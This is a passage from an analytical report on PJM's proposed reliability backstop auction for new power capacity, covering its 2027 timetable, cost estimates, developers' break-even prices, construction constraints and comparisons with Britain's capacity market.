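A faster grid connection could replace part of the incentive. In January, PJM was planning a voluntary program for data centers that bring their own generation, with an expedited connection track for the plants. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM proposed on November 16 to study large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review. An owner in a hurry may care more about opening a year sooner than about $3.5 million. But once the data center is connected, the faster connection no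 longer gives the owner a reason to keep a contract.

Other grid operators included "bring your own capacity" rules in their November filings. If FERC accepts one of them, PJM will have a model for a second attempt. PJM also has a reason to try again because it is answering a FERC order to defend or change its rules for large loads. In a July report in that case, PJM (2026) cited the backstop auction and the curtailment plan as the most direct evidence that it was dealing with the supply problem. FERC has since rejected most of one and suspended the other.

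### The 2027 timetable

PJM accepted FERC's invitation on October 29, giving up the 2026 dates:

| Step | July filing | October amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities report firm large-load growth | No new report | Before March 1, 2027 |
| Bidding | September 30 to October 21, 2026 | March 1 to 28, 2027 |
| Final target | About four weeks after bidding | April 28, 2027 |
| Results | December 2, 2026 | May 10, 2027 |
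| Next base auction after the results | Opening December 9, 2026, for 2029/2030 | May 2027, for 2030/2031 |

Both schedules leave little time between the results and the next base auction. If PJM holds that auction in May 2027 as planned, winners may have only days or weeks to prepare the zero-price offers they must submit. Other bidders would have just as little time to adjust to thousands of megawatts of new competition.

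The trade article *PJM Fixes Data Center Power Auction, Aims for March 2027 Restart* (Marcellus Drilling News, 2026) judged that PJM had fixed all three problems much as FERC suggested. The changes improve PJM's chances but don't resolve the objection from the Office of People's Counsel, because the amendment probably keeps the household fallback.

FERC does not appear to have ruled on the amendment by early December. A ruling on December 28, 60 days after the filing, would give developers two months' notice before bidding. The ruling could come later if PJM asked for a later effective date or if FERC sent PJM questions, which can restart the 60-day period.

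The suspension of the July rules ends around March 1, the day PJM wants to open bidding. If FERC rejected the amendment, the July rules could take effect then, possibly before the hearing was finished. In that case, developers would know their contract terms, which the hearing doesn't cover, but suppliers wouldn't know their final shares of the cost. PJM would probably be reluctant to hold the auction under those conditions.

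Even if FERC approves everything, a party has 30 days to ask it for a rehearing and can then take the case to a federal appeals court. Such cases often take a year or more, so PJM could announce the winners long before a court ruled on the contracts.

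## What the auction would cost and whether it would get plants built

If FERC approves the amendment, the cost will depend mainly on how much PJM buys and how close the average winning bid comes to its $555 limit. The table shows the cost at that limit for the full July target and for Jefferies' low estimate.

| | 6,831 MW | 630 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payments to plant owners | $1.38 billion | $128 million |
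| Part that comes through ordinary capacity bills | $810 million | $75 million |
| Part that comes through the backstop charge | $573 million | $53 million |
| Payments to plant owners over 15 years | $20.8 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Backstop charge over 15 years | $8.6 billion | $0.8 billion |

These figures assume that every plant serves the full term and that the market price stays at $325. The Joint Consumer Advocates reached the same $20.8 billion total in their protest. At a market price of $140, the backstop charge on the full purchase would rise to about $1.03 billion a year, and at $555 it would disappear.

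The full purchase would cost about 8 percent as much as the $16.4 billion July auction and provide about 5 percent as much capacity. The backstop charge alone would be less than a tenth of the $6.3 billion that the market monitor attributed to data centers in that auction. Even if data centers paid all of it, they would cover only a small part of what their demand has added to capacity costs.

Data centers could easily afford the backstop charges, since 15 years of them would equal about 3 percent of what the new sites would cost to build. If the 9,033 MW of large loads on which the July shares are based averaged 80 percent of their maximum demand, the charge would add about 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour to their power costs.

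### Is $555 enough for a new plant?

Aurora Energy Research's June presentation *The Road to Reliability* (2026) gives the most detailed public estimate of what bidders need. It models three plants that open in AEP's Ohio territory in 2030. The amounts are present values in 2025 dollars per kilowatt, except in the last row.

| | Combined-cycle gas | Simple gas turbine | Four-hour battery |
|---|---|---|---|
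| Construction and running costs | $2,423 | $1,841 | $1,077 |
| Earnings from energy and related services | $878 | $111 | $362 |
| Earnings after the contract ends | $275 | $139 | $70 |
| Left for the contract to cover | $1,270 | $1,591 | $645 |
| The same, per kilowatt of accredited capacity | $1,537 | $1,927 | $1,470 |
| Break-even bid per megawatt-day | $500 | $619 | $486 |

The battery costs the least to build, after a federal tax credit. But PJM credits a four-hour battery with much less than its full output, so the battery needs nearly the same price as the combined-cycle plant. The simple turbine runs too rarely to earn much from selling energy.

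Aurora assumes that investors accept a lower return on contract revenue (8 percent a year after inflation) than on market revenue (11 percent). Without that difference, the break-even bids for the battery and the combined-cycle plant would rise from about $500 to $600 per megawatt-day, so a long contract is worth about $100 to a developer. Aurora calls its figures a lower bound because developers may add a margin for connection costs or falling accreditation.

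Inflation probably pushes the bids higher still. Aurora's $500 is enough only if it is in 2025 dollars and rises with prices, but PJM doesn't index its contracts. With 2.5 percent inflation, the combined-cycle plant would need a levelized price of about $640. If higher construction costs raised the plant's total cost from $2,423 to $3,000 per kilowatt, its break-even bid would be about $725, even before adjusting for inflation.

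PJM could still accept some plants at $640, because the limit applies to the average price. If 2,000 MW of uprates and other cheap projects bid $350, the remaining 4,831 MW could average $640. If the same cheap projects bid $500, the rest could average only about $578, which might exclude the combined-cycle plant. Cheap projects that bid well above their costs therefore raise the bill and leave less room under the limit for expensive new plants.

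### Turbines, connections and construction time

A high price won't get a gas plant built if its developer can't obtain a turbine. Aurora Energy Research's *PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026), a February report on the January principles, cites waits of five to seven years for turbines. A developer that ordered one after winning in May 2027 would receive it between 2032 and 2034. PJM requires plants to be in service by June 2032, so the credible gas bidders are mostly companies that have already reserved their equipment. Some will also need pipeline expansions, which can take years to approve and build.

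Connecting to the grid takes time too. In April 2026, PJM closed the first application round under its new connection process, with 811 projects totaling 220 GW. It plans to finish processing them by April 2028, two months before the first delivery year of the backstop contracts begins. A project that gets its connection agreement near the end of that period can't open by June 2028.

The cost of connecting a plant to the grid is hard to predict. Aurora's February report compares two gas plants planned by Competitive Power Ventures. Estimates for grid upgrades were $86 per kilowatt for one plant and $878 for the other, which then withdrew even though PJM had put it on a fast track. Spread over a 13-year contract, $878 per kilowatt comes to about $185 per megawatt-day before financing costs, a third of the $555 limit.

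Developers raised these problems during the consultation. In comments that PJM (2026) published in May, the power developer Tenaska said its participation largely depended on who would carry such risks. Its main concerns included the original June 2031 deadline and exposure to upgrade costs. PJM later extended the deadline by a year but kept developers responsible for the upgrade costs.

Batteries avoid some of these delays because they need neither turbines nor pipelines. Building a battery project often takes one to two years once it has its equipment and grid connection. Modo Energy, which analyzes battery markets, expects backstop auctions to reward projects that can start quickly. Demand response can be even faster because it often needs no new grid connection.

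### How much could open by 2028 and by 2032

PJM's recent auctions give some idea of how much new capacity could open by June 2028. According to Aurora, the four base auctions for 2024/2025 through 2027/2028 brought in an average of about 1.2 GW of new accredited capacity each. The July 2026 auction brought in 525 MW. Developers surveyed by Charles River Associates expected only about a fifth of the projects to be running by 2028/2029.

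Winners will have less than 13 months to meet the first date. A reasonable guess is that the auction adds 500 to 1,000 MW by June 2028, mostly from uprates, demand response and batteries already well advanced. That would fill only about a tenth of the shortfall that PJM based the full purchase on.

More plants could open by 2032. CBRE's *PJM's Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), an April analysis by a property services company, found less than 5 GW of gas and battery projects in PJM's connection queue that were due to open by June 2031. It added a possible 8.7 GW of gas plants that had reportedly secured equipment, for a total of just under 14 GW. If a quarter of those projects failed and data centers signed private contracts for half of the rest, about 5 GW would remain for the auction. Demand response and projects finished in the extra year before PJM's deadline could add to that,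 and some of the private contracts would reduce the amount PJM needs to buy.

The full 6,831 MW is therefore possible by 2032, but only if few projects drop out. The table shows what the purchase would cost at an average price of $555 if every winning project opened on a hypothetical schedule.

| First delivery year | New capacity | Years of payments | Total payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028/2029 | 700 MW | 15 | $2.1 billion |
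| 2029/2030 | 1,000 MW | 14 | $2.8 billion |
| 2030/2031 | 1,000 MW | 13 | $2.6 billion |
| 2031/2032 | 1,500 MW | 12 | $3.6 billion |
| 2032/2033 | 2,631 MW | 11 | $5.9 billion |
| **Total** | **6,831 MW** | | **$17.1 billion** |

Customers would pay $3.7 billion less than the headline figure because they would get much of the capacity later.

A 630 MW auction would be much more likely to fill its gap on time, because a few uprates, batteries and demand response programs could provide that much by 2028. But PJM would then rely heavily on the utilities' lower forecasts.

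### Analysts' estimates and interests

Several firms have published estimates, and most of them do business with companies that the auction affects.

| Analyst | Main estimate | What it rests on | Business interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora Energy Research, February | About 6 GW of purchases would add only 3 GW by 2035 | All winners are combined-cycle gas plants that open in 2032 to 2034 | Sells forecasts and advice to energy investors |
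| Aurora Energy Research, June | The region needs about 30 GW of new capacity by 2031/2032 | PJM's January demand forecast | Same |
| CBRE, April | Under 14 GW of large gas and battery projects could open by mid-2031 | Developers' stated dates and reports of secured equipment | Serves property owners and investors |
| Jefferies, November | PJM may buy as little as 630 MW | Utilities' lower forecasts of large loads | Investment bank with clients who invest in power companies |
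| ICF, November | The October amendment reduces utilities' risks | The revised rules | Advises utilities and other energy companies |

Jefferies' estimates show how quickly these numbers can change. In January, its analysts estimated that more than 12.5 GW of gas plants could be built to offset the shortfalls in two auctions and expected the intervention "to snowball into more", Utility Dive reported. In May, they put the likely target at roughly 9 GW, and by November it might be as little as 630 MW. The three estimates don't measure exactly the same thing, but much of the decline reflects changes in PJM's plan and in the forecasts.

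In June, Aurora forecast a shortfall of 5.8 GW in the July base auction, and the actual shortfall was 6.8 GW. Aurora also expected about 900 MW of new resources, but PJM obtained 525 MW of new generators and upgrades. This is a good reason to be cautious about developers' opening dates, though it is only one auction.

The market monitor has a smaller commercial stake, since it doesn't invest in plants or advise bidders. But it has proposed a rival auction, and its estimates of what data centers cost other customers support its case for removing data center demand from the capacity market.

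### Britain's 15-year agreements

Britain has offered 15-year agreements to new plants since its first capacity auction in December 2014. New and existing plants compete in the same auctions, and existing ones normally get one-year agreements. The first auction cleared at £19.40 per kilowatt a year, or about $83 per megawatt-day at the exchange rate of the time.

New plants won about 2.6 GW of the 49 GW that Britain bought. Well over half of that new capacity was a single gas plant planned at Trafford, near Manchester, whose developer failed to raise the money and never built it. Small gas and diesel engines won many of the long agreements in the early auctions because they were cheap and quick to install.

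Trafford failed partly because its long contract paid too little. PJM's price limit is nearly seven times the price in the first British auction, before adjusting for inflation. Trafford's developer also risked little money, because the initial security for a new plant was only about £5,000 per megawatt. Under PJM's formula, a developer bidding $555 every year would post about $121,500 per megawatt.

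Britain also paid for at least one plant that was already going to be built. The energy company SSE decided in 2018 to build Keadby 2, a large gas plant in Lincolnshire, but didn't win a 15-year agreement for it until 2020.

### Would the plants be built anyway?

PJM's rules could cause the same problem. They exclude projects that already have a capacity commitment but allow projects that are under construction or financed. The ranking by date favors these projects because they can open first.

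In Aurora's February model, about 6 GW of backstop plants displace 3 GW of other gas and solar projects by 2035 because the new plants lower the market price. At the same rate, a 6,831 MW purchase would add only about 3,400 MW to the region. Customers would not have to pay the market price for the displaced plants, so at a market price of $325 per megawatt-day, their net cost would be about $785 per megawatt-day for each megawatt added.

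There are two good replies. First, a plant that opens in 2030 is useful even if it displaces one that would have opened in 2035. Second, the model assumes that the ordinary market would have brought in the 3 GW that the emergency auction displaces, and recent results make that look optimistic. New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement* reports that the July auction included 2 GW of gas capacity from converted coal plants. These conversions are valuable, but they change the fuel at existing plants and add little to total supply.

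PJM could ask each bidder whether it had already made a final decision to invest, and exclude or pay less to those that had. That would save money on projects like Keadby 2. But at a time when PJM most wants developers to hurry, it would also give them a reason to delay their decisions until after the auction. A lower price limit for projects already under construction would be a better compromise.

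### Do repeated interventions scare off investors?

Aurora also modeled a case in which the auction makes investors more wary of PJM and the cost of capital for all other new plants rises by two percentage points. In that case, capacity prices still fell at first, but by the end of the 2030s they were higher than without the auction.

By the June estimates, each percentage point on the cost of capital adds roughly $33 per megawatt-day to a break-even bid, so two points would add about $67 for every plant built outside the auction. Auction winners gain about $100 from the security of a long contract. The total added cost would therefore exceed the winners' total gain once investors build more than about 10 GW outside a full-sized auction, and PJM expects to need several times that much.

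The two points are Aurora's assumption, however, and many of its clients invest in power plants that more intervention would hurt. PJM's price cap and repeated auction delays had already made investors nervous before anyone proposed the backstop auction. Aurora notes that after news of the cap, one Illinois plant, Cordova, signed a contract to supply a neighboring region. The auction could even reduce the risk if PJM follows it with a stable market that offers long contracts to everyone.

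Regulators have reversed themselves on such guarantees before. According to Aurora Energy Research, New England's grid operator offered new plants a fixed price for up to seven years, until FERC ordered it to stop in 2020 because of the offer's "price suppressive effects". Investors can't assume that PJM or FERC will offer the same terms in a later round.

### Does the auction favor gas?

Tom Rutigliano of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, supported the members' plan that PJM's board later rejected. Utility Dive quoted him as saying that the plan would avoid "an expensive boondoggle that benefits fossil fuel companies at public expense".

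The rules don't reserve anything for gas, and ranking by date disadvantages gas plants still waiting for turbines. Batteries can start operating earlier and, by Aurora's estimate, at a similar price. If PJM buys only 630 MW, it may not choose any new gas plants.

If PJM bought the full 6,831 MW, much of it would probably come from gas plants. Early projects would run out well before PJM reached that total, and most of the large projects that CBRE thought could open by mid-2031 were gas plants. The contract's length also encourages investment in plants that will burn gas long after 2043.

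The backstop would do almost nothing for the solar projects in PJM's queue, because solar farms provide little power on winter mornings and evenings, when PJM is often most at risk. A 100 MW solar farm credited with 10 MW would earn about $2 million a year at $555 per MW-day, while a gas plant of the same size credited with 80 MW would earn about $16 million. This is a fair result in an auction for capacity.

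### Is the purchase too small or too late?

The auction is too late to prevent a shortage in 2028. If demand grows as PJM forecast in January, the region will have to get through that year's summer mainly by running its existing plants and asking customers to use less power. PJM could not fix this by raising the $555 limit, because a large new plant can't be built within 13 months at any price.

Whether the auction is too small depends on how much demand arrives. Aurora's estimate of 30 GW by 2031/2032 is more than four times the July target. A Wood Mackenzie report cited by the law firm White & Case found that PJM's utilities had committed to serve new large load equal to twice the region's planned new generation. Charles River Associates' *PJM Reliability Backstop RFI Summary* (2026) lists 47 large-load projects averaging about 850 MW, or about 40 GW in total.

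Many of those data centers will probably be late or never open. The Joint Consumer Advocates cite a JPMorgan analysis that found more than 60 percent of data center capacity planned for completion in 2027 was not yet under construction. They also note that the utility Exelon cut its "high probability" data center load in PJM by 7 GW, to 11 GW, after removing speculative projects.

The supply of projects would also limit a larger auction. If PJM doubled the July target, it would have to accept nearly every large project that CBRE thought could open by mid-2031, including those that data centers want for themselves. Sellers would know this and raise their bids. Faster connection studies and more turbine production would add more supply by 2032 than a higher target would.

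The cost of buying too much capacity depends on whether demand arrives late or never arrives. The advocates calculate that 1,000 MW bought for a data center that never opens would cost more than $3 billion over 15 years at $555 per MW-day. If the data center opened two years late, the capacity bought for those two years would cost about $405 million. PJM could reasonably accept that risk for projects with signed contracts and construction under way, but not for the many that have neither.
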